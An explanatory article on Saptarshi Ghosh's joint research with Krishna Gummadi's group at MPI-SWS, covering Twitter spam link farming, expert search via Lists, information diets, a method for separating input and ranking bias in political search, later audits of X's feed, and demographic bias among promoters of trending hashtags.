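# Saptarshi Ghosh and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems: joint research on bias in online platforms

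## The people, the institutions and the early work on Twitter

Saptarshi Ghosh is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur. Since 2012 Ghosh has published with Krishna Gummadi's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a German public research institute in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern. The partnership is known for measuring how online platforms select what people see, first in Twitter's search results and trending topics and later in Amazon's recommendations. Its studies of bias, which date mostly from 2017 onwards, grew out of earlier work on spam, expertise and the mix of topics in a user's feed on Twitter (renamed X in 2023).

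### Who worked where

Ghosh earned a first degree at Shibpur, near Kolkata, in 2005, then a master's degree (2007) and a doctorate (2013) at IIT Kharagpur, according to *Saptarshi Ghosh*, a staff page of the Indian Institute of Engineering Science and Technology, Shibpur. The collaboration began before Ghosh finished the doctorate, and at least three joint papers appeared in 2012. The Indo-German Max Planck Centre for Computer Science helped fund two of them, one on spammers and one on finding experts. Ghosh listed MPI-SWS as an additional affiliation on the paper about finding experts.

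A postdoctoral fellowship from the Humboldt Foundation then took Ghosh to Saarbrücken. The foundation lists 1 October 2014 as the start date and Gummadi as the host. Ghosh was also an assistant professor at IIEST Shibpur, which a 2015 paper lists alongside MPI-SWS as an affiliation, and has worked at IIT Kharagpur since January 2017. Ghosh stayed connected to MPI-SWS after the fellowship through two Max Planck awards. The Max Planck-India Mobility Grant paid for research visits to MPI-SWS over four years; the Humboldt Foundation dates it to 2016, IIEST Shibpur to 2015. In 2021 Ghosh received a Max Planck Partner Group. The Max Planck Society funds these groups abroad, led by scientists who have returned home after a stay at one of its institutes, so that they can keep working with their former hosts.

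Abhijnan Chakraborty, who was a doctoral student at IIT Kharagpur during the early joint work, heads a second Partner Group there, separate from Ghosh's, on Responsible AI. In his departmental profile, *Abhijnan Chakraborty*, he names Gummadi and Niloy Ganguly of IIT Kharagpur as joint supervisors of his doctorate. Ganguly also coauthored most of the early Twitter papers. The main junior partners on the German side were two doctoral students at MPI-SWS, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Juhi Kulshrestha. Gummadi advised Kulshrestha's thesis, and she thanks Ghosh as a mentor in its acknowledgements.

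Gummadi heads the Networked Systems group at MPI-SWS and measured large internet systems before turning to social media. MPI-SWS's *Krishna Gummadi's Short Bio* lists a 2017 Advanced Grant from the European Research Council for a project on fair social computing. The grant was worth 2.49 million euros over five years, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Krishna Gummadi awarded ERC Advanced Grant*. The proposal's first concern is implicit bias in online search and recommendations, and its stated aim is to define fairness in a way that researchers can measure by observing a running system. By then the group had been studying Twitter for five years.

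### How Twitter selected what people saw

A Twitter user *follows* other accounts, which need not follow back, and receives their short posts, called tweets. Users can *retweet*, or forward, someone else's tweet to their own followers. A *hashtag* is a word marked with # that links a tweet to a subject and makes it easy to find. In late 2009, Twitter introduced *Lists*, which let users group accounts under a name such as "Tennis players" and read their tweets together. *Search* returns tweets that match a query, and *trending topics* are hashtags and phrases that Twitter displays because many people have suddenly begun to post them.

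In 2011 Twitter users posted about 150 million tweets a day, far more than anyone could read, so what a person saw depended on whom they followed and on how search and recommendation systems ranked the rest. Search engines ranked a tweet partly by its text and partly by its author's influence, which they estimated from the author's followers. Spammers had noticed that a large following therefore made a user's tweets more visible.

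### Followers as a poor measure of standing

Ghosh, Viswanath and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and Combating Link Farming in the Twitter Social Network*, asked where spammers got their followers. They used an August 2009 snapshot of the whole network, with about 55 million accounts and nearly two billion follow links. In February 2011 they found that Twitter had suspended 379,340 of those accounts. Twitter also suspended accounts for inactivity, so they kept only the 41,352 that had posted at least one web address blacklisted by a link-shortening service.

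These spammers, fewer than one user in a thousand, had followed over 15 million accounts, or 27% of the network, in the hope of being followed back. A group of 100,000 accounts supplied 60% of all the links the spammers acquired, and most of these accounts were popular and real. The researchers had expected the links to come from fake accounts and from ordinary users with very few followers, who would follow back out of politeness. About 71% of the 100,000 had more than 1,000 followers, compared with less than 0.3% of a random sample. More than three quarters were still active two years later, and three volunteers who independently checked 100 of these active accounts agreed that 86 belonged to genuine users. The 100,000 included Barack Obama's campaign account, Britney Spears's account, and many marketers and bloggers. The researchers call them "social capitalists", people who follow back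 almost anyone because followers bring them influence. This motive is a conjecture, but profile texts such as "will follow back" support it, as does a small trial. A new account with two tweets followed 500 of these users, and 65 followed it back within three days. It then ranked in the top 9% of all Twitter users by PageRank, Google's measure of importance in a network of links.

The remedy that they proposed, Collusionrank, turns PageRank round. In PageRank an account gains from the standing of those who follow it. In Collusionrank it loses by the bad standing of those whom it follows. The score c of an account n is

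c(n) = α · Σ [c(m) / F(m)] + (1 − α) · d(n)

where the sum runs over every account m that n follows, F(m) is the number of m's followers, and α is 0.85. The term d(n) is −1/|S| if n belongs to the set S of known spammers and zero otherwise. Blame thus starts at the known spammers and spreads to their followers, then to the followers of those followers, growing thinner as it goes. With only 600 known spammers as a start, and with the result added to ordinary PageRank, 94% of all 41,352 spammers fell into the bottom tenth of the ranking.

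The penalty also demoted 98% of the social capitalists. It was meant to make people choose their contacts more carefully, and it did fall mainly on the worst cases. Among capitalists who had ranked in the top 100,000, the heavily demoted ones followed a median of 88 spammers, compared with 27 for the others. Still, these were mostly legitimate users posting legitimate content, and a change in a formula would have made them almost invisible in search. The paper treats this purely as spam defence, but the group's later work measures this power of rankings.

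### Cognos: expertise according to other people

If follower counts are easy to inflate, some other sign of standing is needed. *Cognos* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2012) describes a search engine that finds experts using only Twitter Lists. People who add an account to a List called "Astronomers" do so for their own convenience, but everyone else can then see what that account is good for.

Cognos worked in three stages. In the first, the team gathered 88 million Lists for the accounts that appeared on at least ten, about 1.3 million out of 54 million, with a cap of 2,000 Lists per account. In the second, the software turned List names and descriptions into topics. It split run-together names ("TennisPlayers") into words, dropped filler such as "Twitter" and "List", kept nouns and adjectives, and merged near-identical words from different languages, such as "politics" and "politica".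 Each account ended up with a set of topics and a count of how often each occurred. The topics could be specific even for little-known people. Mark Sanderson, a researcher with 320 followers, was on only 12 Lists, and from those Cognos derived "information retrieval", "search" and "ml", for machine learning.

In the third stage, Cognos ranked the accounts for each query. It scored how well the query matched an account's topics and multiplied that score by the logarithm of the number of Lists on which the account appeared. The second factor favours people who are already well known, but only moderately, because an account on 1,000 Lists gets one and a half times the weight of an account on 100, rather than ten times.

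The researchers advertised the system to a few hundred people at each of their three home institutions and asked them to judge it. Across 55 prepared queries, these volunteers marked 1,680 of 2,136 results (78.7%) as relevant. Some of the other judgments reflect gaps in the volunteers' knowledge more than flaws in the system. Werner Vogels, a principal architect of Amazon's cloud services, received four votes as relevant to "cloud computing" and six as not relevant, presumably from people who had not heard of him.

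A second test compared Cognos with Twitter's own expert search. Volunteers typed whatever queries they liked and saw the two lists of results side by side, unlabelled. Only 27 queries came up more than once. On those, the majority preferred Cognos for 12 and Twitter for 11, with four ties. The sample was small, and Twitter's results excluded every account created after 2009 because Cognos had no data on them. Still, a draw was a good result for a system with a single source of evidence. Twitter's search relied partly on what people wrote about themselves, so searches for astrophysicists returned the comedian Jimmy Fallon, whose profile jokingly said "astrophysicist". Cognos did badly on the names of celebrities and organisations, which seldom occur in List titles.

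Ghosh and colleagues conceded that anyone could create fake Lists to promote an account, though they had seen little of this. The public service has since closed because changes to Twitter's data access since 2023 stopped it from working, according to MPI-SWS's *Cognos Whom-To-Follow*. Its method of inferring what someone is about from what other people say became the group's standard tool.

### Which tweets to sample

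Hardly anyone outside Twitter could obtain all tweets, so most studies relied on a random 1% that Twitter gave away. In *On Sampling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013), Ghosh, Zafar and colleagues compared this random sample with tweets from experts, whom they again identified through Lists. From the first 50 million Twitter accounts, they picked the 584,759 that appeared on at least ten Lists for some topic, and collected everything these experts posted in December 2012. They then cut the random sample to the same size, about 63 million tweets.

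Paid workers classified 200 English tweets from each collection. They found useful information on a specific topic in 43% of the experts' tweets and 7% of the random ones; 82% of the random tweets were chatter. Of a million web addresses from each source, 129 of the experts' were blacklisted, compared with 1,520 of the random ones. The first report of the Sandy Hook school shooting appeared about ten minutes earlier in the experts' tweets than in the random sample, and the experts' tweets were also first on the two other events examined. Three events are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible reason is that journalists are on many Lists, and their tweets reached the random sample only after enough people had passed them on.

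Such a sample includes ordinary users' posts only when an expert chooses to repeat them. *Sampling Content from Online Social Networks*, the longer journal version published in 2015 by Zafar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, reports that 73% of what the experts retweeted came originally from non-experts. When the singer Jenni Rivera died in an air crash, the first tweet about it in the data came from a user with 180 followers, and it spread after an expert with 23,000 followers forwarded it. The experts were early adopters, and therefore disproportionately from the United States and other English-speaking countries. The journal version also explains that the team used Lists to identify experts because spammers can gain followers easily, while a place on a List with a specific name is harder to get.

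The two samples covered different topics. Zafar and colleagues used an algorithm that groups words which tend to occur together to extract 100 topics from each stream. Half of the topics in the random stream concerned lifestyle or entertainment, and human judges could not interpret another 21. Among the experts' topics, 33 concerned lifestyle or entertainment, 11 business and 15 sport, compared with two for business and six for sport in the random stream. The experts' stream is better for a search engine, but it is useless for measuring what share of users care about a topic, because only a random sample keeps the proportions. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommended using both.

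### Information diets

In *Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2015) shifted their focus from the platform as a whole to individual users. They define an *information diet* as the share of a set of tweets that falls under each of 18 topics, from politics to food. It can describe the tweets a user posts, those they receive from the accounts they follow, or those Twitter recommends to them.

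Tweets are too short and informal for software of that time to classify reliably by their words, so the researchers again relied on information about people. They checked which of 771,000 experts identified through Lists had posted the hashtags and web addresses in a tweet. If at least ten had, they computed the fraction of those experts who specialised in each topic, divided it by the total number of experts on that topic so that topics with many experts would not always win, and chose the topic with the highest result. This method assigned a topic to 98% of popular hashtags, while a commercial language-analysis service assigned one to only 22.5%. Human judges found the assigned topic relevant for 59% of popular hashtags and 50% of random ones, compared with 44% and 51% for the commercial service. With errors this large, the diets are useful for showing large contrasts but not differences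 of a few points.

To compare print with Twitter, the team classified three days of print editions of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *The Economist*. Sport took up 15% of the printed *New York Times* and 67% of the output of its sports account on Twitter. News organisations had split their coverage into separate feeds, so a reader who followed only the main account got a different mix of topics from the printed paper's without being told. Other popular accounts were also narrow, with 500 verified users devoting, on average, between 20% and 50% of their output to their main topic.

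Users received an even narrower range of topics. Among 500 randomly chosen users who followed at least 20 accounts, 80% received more than half of their information on just one or two topics, and entertainment was the leading topic for about half of the users. The researchers could see what arrived in a user's feed, but not what the user read.

Recommendations were harder to observe because Twitter showed them only to the user who received them. The team therefore set up 15 test accounts, each following exactly the same accounts as a real user, and recorded the top ten recommended tweets every half hour for a week in December 2014. They compared the mix of topics in the recommended tweets with the mix in the tweets each account received from the accounts it followed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It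 ranged from 0.043, where the two were nearly identical, to 0.893. The account with the highest divergence received many tweets about cars and the environment, but Twitter recommended tweets about politics, religion and science.

Kulshrestha and colleagues concluded that recommendations partly corrected the imbalance in what users had chosen for themselves. They attributed this to Twitter drawing its suggestions from the wider circle of a user's contacts, whose interests differ from the user's own. The finding runs against the common worry that personalisation only narrows what people see, but it rests on 15 accounts that never clicked or posted anything, so Twitter had little to personalise on except whom they followed. "Balance" here also means resemblance to a newspaper, and the newspapers' coverage was itself heavily weighted towards some topics, with politics and law filling 29% of the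 *New York Times*.

Measuring a user's information diet by topic does not capture what most people mean by bias, because two users may both get a third of their tweets from politics and see opposite sides of it. The authors noted that the idea could extend to opinions. *Quantifying & Characterizing Information Diets of Social Media Users* (Kulshrestha, 2018), the doctoral thesis that came out of this work, extends it from topics to political perspectives, and from feeds and recommendations to search. The search part began as a 2017 paper with Ghosh, Gummadi and others on whether political slant in Twitter's search results comes from the tweets or from their ranking. In the same year, Chakraborty, Ghosh and their coauthors examined which groups of users make a topic trend.

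## How to tell biased data from biased ranking in political search

A search for a politician may return mostly posts by the other party's supporters because the search engine ranks those posts higher, or because those supporters write most of the posts that match the search. Someone who sees only the results cannot tell which is the cause, and a new ranking formula would not change who posts.

*Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to separate bias in the data from bias in the ranking, and tested it on Twitter during the US presidential primaries. Motahhare Eslami and coauthor Karrie Karahalios were at the University of Illinois. The work was partly motivated by an experiment in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more by slanting search rankings. The longer journal version, *Search bias quantification*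 (2018), adds a comparison with Google.

### Input, output and ranking bias

The method treats a search as two steps. The engine collects every post that matches the query, then puts those posts in order. Each post has a score s between −1 (Republican) and +1 (Democratic). *Input bias* is the average score of all n posts that match the query q:

IB(q) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

This is the slant a user would meet, on average, by reading matching posts at random. *Output bias* describes the ranked list, and it gives higher places more weight because users look at them more and trust them more. Let B(q,i) be the average score of the top i results. Output bias at rank r is the mean of these running averages:

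OB(q,r) = [B(q,1) + B(q,2) + … + B(q,r)] / r

The top post enters every running average, while the post at rank r enters only the last. On a page of 20 results, the top post therefore carries 18% of the total weight and the bottom one 0.25%. *Ranking bias* is the difference between the two measures:

RB(q,r) = OB(q,r) − IB(q)

Suppose five posts match a query, two scored +1 and three scored −1, so the input bias is −0.2. If the engine ranks the two +1 posts first, the running averages are 1, 1, 0.33, 0 and −0.2, so the output bias is about +0.43 and the ranking bias about +0.63. If it ranks them last, the running averages are −1, −1, −1, −0.5 and −0.2, so the output bias is −0.74 and the ranking bias −0.54.

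A random order has an expected ranking bias of zero. Each post is equally likely to be in any place, so the expected score at each place and the expected value of every running average both equal the input average. A single random order can still have a ranking bias far from zero, as the five posts show, so the researchers averaged their measures over many snapshots of the results.

A search engine can have a ranking bias even if its formula ignores politics. If one party's supporters happen to write the posts that get the most retweets, for example, an engine that ranks by retweets will put their posts nearer the top.

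### Scoring a post by its author

This requires a score for each post. As with information diets, the researchers relied on who posted a tweet rather than on its words. They scored each tweet by its *source bias*, the inferred political leaning of its author.

They started from two seed sets: 865 accounts that other users had labelled as Democrats in their Twitter Lists, and 1,348 labelled as Republicans. They then described every user by the topics of the accounts that the user follows. Someone who follows three accounts labelled "politics" and four labelled "music" gets a count of 3 for politics and 4 for music. A standard weighting called tf-idf turns these counts into a vector by multiplying 1 + log f by log(N/n), where f is the number of accounts the user follows on a topic, N is the number of users in the data, and n is the number of users who follow anyone on that topic. This gives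 little weight to topics that nearly everybody follows.

The researchers added up the vectors in each seed set to get a typical Democratic vector and a typical Republican one. The two also differ outside politics, with sport weighing more in the Republican vector and technology and entertainment weighing more in the Democratic one. To score a user, the researchers measured how closely the user's vector points the same way as each typical vector (the cosine similarity). They then subtracted the Republican similarity from the Democratic one and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and +1. They treated scores between −0.03 and 0.03 as neutral.

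The method could score 98% of US senators and got 92% of those right. Among 1,101 ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles, it could score 91% and got 86% of those right. Those it couldn't score had protected accounts or followed too few people. Everyone in both groups had a declared side, which makes the task easier. In a third test, 50 paid workers judged each of 200 users who had retweeted one of the parties' accounts. The method's scores matched the workers' judgments for more than 80% of the clearly partisan users but only 45% of those in the middle.

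### A week of searches in December 2015

Kulshrestha and colleagues chose 25 queries: the names of the 17 candidates and eight phrases or hashtags for the televised debates, such as "dem debate" and #gopdebate. They dropped hashtags that revealed the searcher's view, such as #hillarycantdebate. They saved the first page of 20 "top" results for each query every ten minutes from 14 to 21 December 2015, a week with one debate for each party. They did this without logging in, to limit personalisation, and collected 28,800 snapshots. For the input data, they collected 8.2 million tweets containing the queries from Twitter's live stream.

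| Query | Input bias | Ranking bias | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.40 | −0.31 |
| Average of 3 Democratic candidates | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Average of 14 Republican candidates | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Average of 4 Democratic debate queries | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
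| Average of 4 Republican debate queries | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The input leaned Democratic on average even for Republican candidates, largely because Twitter as a whole did. A random sample of 1,000 users scored 0.25, and a random sample of 1,000 tweets scored 0.30. For Sanders, most of the slant in the results was already in the input. The ranking mattered more for Bush. Slightly more Democrats than Republicans were tweeting about him, but the top results leaned Republican.

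On average, ranking shifted the search results for each party's candidates towards that party, but for four Republicans, including Trump, it did the opposite. Clinton and Trump led their parties' polls, and ranking shifted the results for both towards the Democrats, which the researchers read as favouring Clinton. They note that the output bias for Clinton was seven times the input bias, but that ratio is large mainly because the input bias was close to zero.

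Small changes in the wording of a query also affected output bias. It was 0.53 for "Republican debate" and 0.31 for "rep debate", although the input for "rep debate" was more Democratic. Timing mattered too. In the journal version by Kulshrestha and colleagues, output bias for "dem debate" averaged 0.77 in the three hours before the Democratic debate and 0.96 in the three hours after it.

To see whether popularity could explain the ranking bias, the researchers reordered the results by retweets alone, then by favourites (now called likes) alone. Bush's ranking bias was −0.40 under Twitter's ranking, −0.46 by retweets and −0.34 by favourites. Trump's was 0.10, 0.06 and 0.09, and Clinton's was 0.18, 0.33 and 0.25. The researchers concluded that popularity explains much of the bias, but that other factors also affect the ranking for some queries. For "democratic debate", for example, Twitter's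 ranking added a bias of only 0.05, while ranking by retweets added 0.21.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. According to the journal version, the researchers reordered only posts that Twitter had already placed among its top results. The alternative rankings therefore reflect Twitter's selection, which accounts for some of the agreement. The test reveals little about why those posts, out of thousands, reached the first page.

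### Weak points and the authors' replies

An author's leaning predicts the leaning of strongly partisan tweets well, but not that of other tweets. Paid workers judged the text of 881 tweets from the search results without seeing who had written them. Authors whom the method had scored as Republican wrote 75% of the strongly Republican tweets, and those scored as Democratic wrote 80% of the strongly Democratic ones. But Democratic-leaning authors wrote more than half of the *weakly* Republican tweets. In the journal version, which uses broader categories, only 17% of neutral tweets came from authors scored as neutral, while 55% came from authors scored as Democratic. Some of the Democratic slant in the table may therefore come from neutral tweets by Democratic-leaning authors.

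The team replies that judging the text by software would have been worse. They trained two standard classifiers on the words of the tweets. One recognised 39% of Republican tweets and 26% of Democratic ones, and the other labelled most tweets Republican. This was a fair defence for 2017, though both classifiers looked only at single words. Researchers now use language models to classify the text directly.

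A more awkward problem is that the score does not measure whether a post supports or opposes the person searched for. Kulshrestha and colleagues recognise this and use it to argue that opponents' posts can hurt a popular candidate. They print ten tweets drawn at random from opponents' posts in the results for Clinton and Trump, and describe all ten as criticism or ridicule. Several plainly are, but one links to a local news story about where Trump's Michigan donations came from, and one of the Clinton tweets mocks Trump instead. Ten tweets are also too few to establish how often opponents attack. In the primaries, Bush's rivals were fellow Republicans, so a Republican-leaning page of results about him would have the same output bias whether it was full of praise or full of attacks by Trump's supporters.

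The subtraction depends on having the right input, but the stream the researchers collected contained only 74.8% of the tweets that appeared in the search results. If the missing tweets leaned differently from the rest, that difference would show up as ranking bias.

Even with a complete input, the difference between output and input measures the combined effect of everything the engine does, so it can't show which factor is responsible. The researchers acknowledge this, saying that a ranking system has hundreds of hidden features, that they did not set out to reverse-engineer Twitter's, and that engineers with inside access could take the inquiry further. In the journal version, they add that they do not claim the bias is intentional and that they found no consistent preference for one party. Their searches were not personalised, though most real searches are. They expect personalisation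 to make the biases worse, but they did not test this.

### Remedies for slanted results

The simplest remedy is to build balance into the ranking, for example by alternating posts from each side. However, a post promoted for its leaning may be less relevant or less recent than the one it displaces, and the right trade-off probably varies with the subject and the user.

Labelling each result with its political leaning does not change the order of the results. Kulshrestha and colleagues cite a study by Epstein and others in which alerts about biased rankings reduced the rankings' effect on undecided voters. A third design shows Democratic and Republican results in two separate lists, each in the engine's original order, so a searcher can see which side dominates and read the other side's best-ranked posts. The team built this "split search" as a live service for Twitter but did not test how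 people used it. The group's public Twitter tools have since closed. All three designs are subject to the errors of source bias, which would be most visible in the labels, since a neutral report by a Democrat would be labelled Democratic.

### Twitter compared with Google

Nobody outside Google can collect every page that matches a query, so outsiders cannot measure its input or ranking bias. They can still compare its output with another engine's. For the same week, the team saved Google's top 20 results for the candidates' names and the four debate phrases without hashtags, and compared them with the results of Twitter's "news" filter. They scored news outlets using an existing list of media leanings, treated Wikipedia as neutral and gave each candidate's own pages the leaning of the candidate's party.

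Google's results mostly leaned towards the party of the person searched for, averaging 0.63 for Democrats and −0.26 for Republicans. Twitter's news results averaged 0.47 for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans. The two platforms differed most for Trump, at −0.52 on Google and 0.54 on Twitter. Google's results also varied much less over time, with a standard deviation of 0.046 compared with 0.452 for Twitter's.

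One reason is that candidates controlled 24% of the Google results for their names, through their websites and social media profiles, but only 7% of the Twitter results. The scoring rule gives these pages the candidate's own leaning, which by itself produces part of the finding. If a quarter of a Republican's results count as −1 and the rest average zero, the overall average is about −0.25, almost exactly Google's average for Republicans. The comparison is also uneven because the team could score 86% of Google's results but only 45% of Twitter's.

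### Recent evidence on X

Twitter, now X, changed owners in 2022. The recent evidence on its political slant comes from feeds rather than search. Most studies compare the algorithmic "For You" feed with the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A feed has no query, so there is no fixed set of matching posts from which to compute an input bias.

The best evidence of an effect on people comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Based on software classification of the posts' text, conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts from news organisations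 made up 11% of the algorithmic feed and 27% of the chronological one. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became slightly more conservative on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations, but there was no detectable change in which party they supported. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, possibly because users kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

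For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, each operated by a language model playing a fixed character. The share of right-leaning posts was 23.3% higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The share of left-leaning posts was 6.1% lower, but that difference could be due to chance. They point out that the algorithmic feed also draws on accounts the user does not follow, so the two feeds differ in both the pool of posts and their order. The 2017 design was meant to measure these two effects separately.

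*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) comes closer to that design. It compares each party's share of the posts by 436 politicians with its share of their appearances in the For You feed. The far-right AfD appeared more than any other party, and the parties at both extremes were over-represented. Engagement accounted for part of this, and unknown factors linked to party accounted for the rest. The comparison works with eight parties, which a single scale from −1 to +1 could not represent. Kulshrestha and colleagues had suggested giving each post a separate score for every party, but had not tried it.

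How large the slant looks also depends on what it is compared with. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reports an audit of Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, in which the algorithm's effects were small compared with the differences between accounts that followed left-leaning networks and accounts that followed right-leaning ones.

Some of this work tries to identify which factor is responsible, a question the subtraction leaves open. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports on a study that points to replies. Users argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm then shows them more such posts, which affects left-leaning users most. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, examined feeds collected from 806 US users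 in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feed, but the gain disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to it or retweeted it. These are correlations from two weeks of data, but they suggest that the algorithm rewarded agitating posts and attention from Musk, and that right-leaning accounts had more of both.

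## Whose posts make a topic trend

A topic that Twitter lists as trending reaches many people who would never have searched for it, and news outlets sometimes report on it as something the public is talking about. Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017), in *Who Makes Trends?*, asked whether the users whose early posts make a topic trend resemble Twitter's users as a whole. Like input bias in search, this concerns what goes into an algorithm rather than how the algorithm works. Ghosh and Gummadi were coauthors, along with Johnnatan Messias and Fabricio Benevenuto of the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil.

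The researchers distinguish a topic's *promoters*, who posted on it before Twitter listed it as trending, from its *adopters*, who posted on it afterwards.

### Demographics from profile pictures

From July to September 2016, the team collected Twitter's random 1% sample, which came to more than 340 million tweets from around 50 million users. Every five minutes they also saved the topics trending in the United States. Of the 11,797 topics that trended, they studied only the 5,810 hashtags.

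Only 0.2% of the users listed their age, and an earlier study had found that two thirds of users lacked a proper name from which to infer gender. The team therefore sent profile pictures to Face++, a commercial face-analysis service that returns a gender (male or female), a race (white, black or Asian) and an estimated age. Dropping users whose picture showed no face or several faces left about 1.7 million of the roughly 4 million US users with a valid picture URL.

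These 1.7 million people are the baseline for every comparison in the study. They all post and show their face, so the baseline leaves out people who only read. The table gives percentages for the baseline, the US population and the promoters of three hashtags that trended around Independence Day.

| Group | US population | Twitter baseline | #GodBlessAmerica | #AmericaWasNeverGreat | #GrowingUpInABlackChurch |
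|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.8 | 53.1 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| White | 72.4 | 67.9 | 80.7 | 63.1 | 32.8 |
| Black | 12.6 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Asian | 4.8 | 18.3 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Aged 13–19 | 13.6 | 29.3 | 17.2 | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Aged 20–39 | 26.7 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| Aged 40–64 | 33.2 | 9.3 | 17.9 | 11.3 | 3.5 |

The baseline is much younger than the country's population, and its share of Asians is almost four times as high. Part of the difference in the Asian share may be an artefact, because Face++ had no category for Hispanic people and so classified them as white, black or Asian.

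### Promoters and adopters

Chakraborty and colleagues analysed the 1,430 trending hashtags, about a quarter of the total, for which they had classified at least 100 promoters. For each hashtag, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the promoters were drawn at random from the baseline. They counted a difference as significant if this probability was below 5%.

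Promoters differed significantly from the baseline in gender for 61% of trends, in race for 80%, in age for 77%, and in the three attributes combined for 88%. Random draws would produce a significant difference for only about 5% of trends, so most trends clearly started with an unrepresentative crowd. The percentages do not measure how unrepresentative these crowds were, because a gap of a few points is significant when a trend has thousands of promoters.

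To compare promoters with adopters, the team measured how far each crowd was from the baseline. They treated the shares of the groups as coordinates and took the straight-line distance:

Divergence = ‖d − d₀‖

Here d contains the crowd's shares and d₀ contains the baseline's. For the promoters of #GodBlessAmerica, the racial shares differ from the baseline by 0.128, −0.034 and −0.093, which gives a divergence of 0.16. On average, adopters were closer to the baseline than promoters were. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that a much wider population takes up a topic once it trends.

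That is plausible, but measured divergence tends to be lower in larger groups. A random sample of 100 users has a typical racial divergence of about 0.07, compared with 0.02 for a sample of 1,000. If adopters outnumbered promoters, as seems likely, their divergence would have been lower for that reason alone. The study also has no comparison group of similar topics that Twitter did not list, so it cannot separate the effect of the listing from the ordinary spread of a popular topic.

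### The 80% rule

A significant difference can go in either direction, so Chakraborty and colleagues identified under-represented groups with a rule of thumb that US regulators use to look for discrimination in hiring. They call a group under-represented among a topic's promoters if its share of them is less than 80% of its share of the baseline. Black users make up 13.7% of the baseline, so their threshold is 0.8 × 13.7%, or about 11%. They were 10.3% of the promoters of #GodBlessAmerica, just low enough to count as under-represented.

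The published percentages for #GodBlessAmerica are consistent with 145 promoters, 15 of them black. With one more black promoter among the 145, black users would have been above the threshold. In a random draw of 145 users from the baseline, the share of black users would fall below the threshold about one time in seven. The rule includes no significance test, so only the pattern over many trends can be informative.

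The Twitter version of the four-fifths rule also differs from the hiring version. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists for treating the rule as a general definition of discrimination. In hiring, regulators compare each group's selection rate with that of the *most successful* group, and courts give more weight to significance tests. The Twitter version compares a group's share of promoters with its baseline share. Women were 46.0% of the promoters of #Freedom, or 87% of their baseline share, so they pass this test. Men were at 115% of theirs, so women's rate was only 75% of men's and they would fail the hiring version. Watkins and colleagues do not discuss Twitter, but they point out that courts often dispute which population is the right one for comparison. For trends, it could be all users or only those who post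 hashtags.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that, across the 1,430 trends, women were under-represented more often than men, although most users are women. Black and Asian users were under-represented more often than users of other races, as were adolescents and middle-aged users compared with other age groups. When the researchers combined gender, race and age, middle-aged black women were the most under-represented group.

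### Middle-aged black women

This last finding is the most striking in the paper but also the least secure, because it depends on Face++ getting gender, race and age right at once. Three volunteers labelled 100 of the profile pictures, and Face++ matched the majority label for gender in 88% of cases, for race in 79% and for age group in 68%. The age figure rises to 83% if either group counts as correct for people near a boundary. If the errors were independent, Face++ would have put about half of all users in the right combination of gender, race and age.

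Other researchers have measured how these errors vary between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested Face++ in the spring of 2017 on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Face++ misclassified the gender of 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, found a gap of 21 percentage points between black women and the best-recognised groups on high-quality portraits of Americans, but at most 2.5 points between groups on pictures of celebrities. They warn that such biases can lead researchers who use Face++ on Twitter to draw false conclusions.

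The error rate on Twitter was probably well below 34.5%, because at that rate black women on Twitter would have outnumbered black men by almost four to one. More importantly, the same software classified both the promoters and the baseline, so if it misclassifies a third of black women as men, it does so in both groups. Such errors tend to hide real differences between the groups. They would create a false gap only if promoters' pictures were systematically harder to classify than those of other users.

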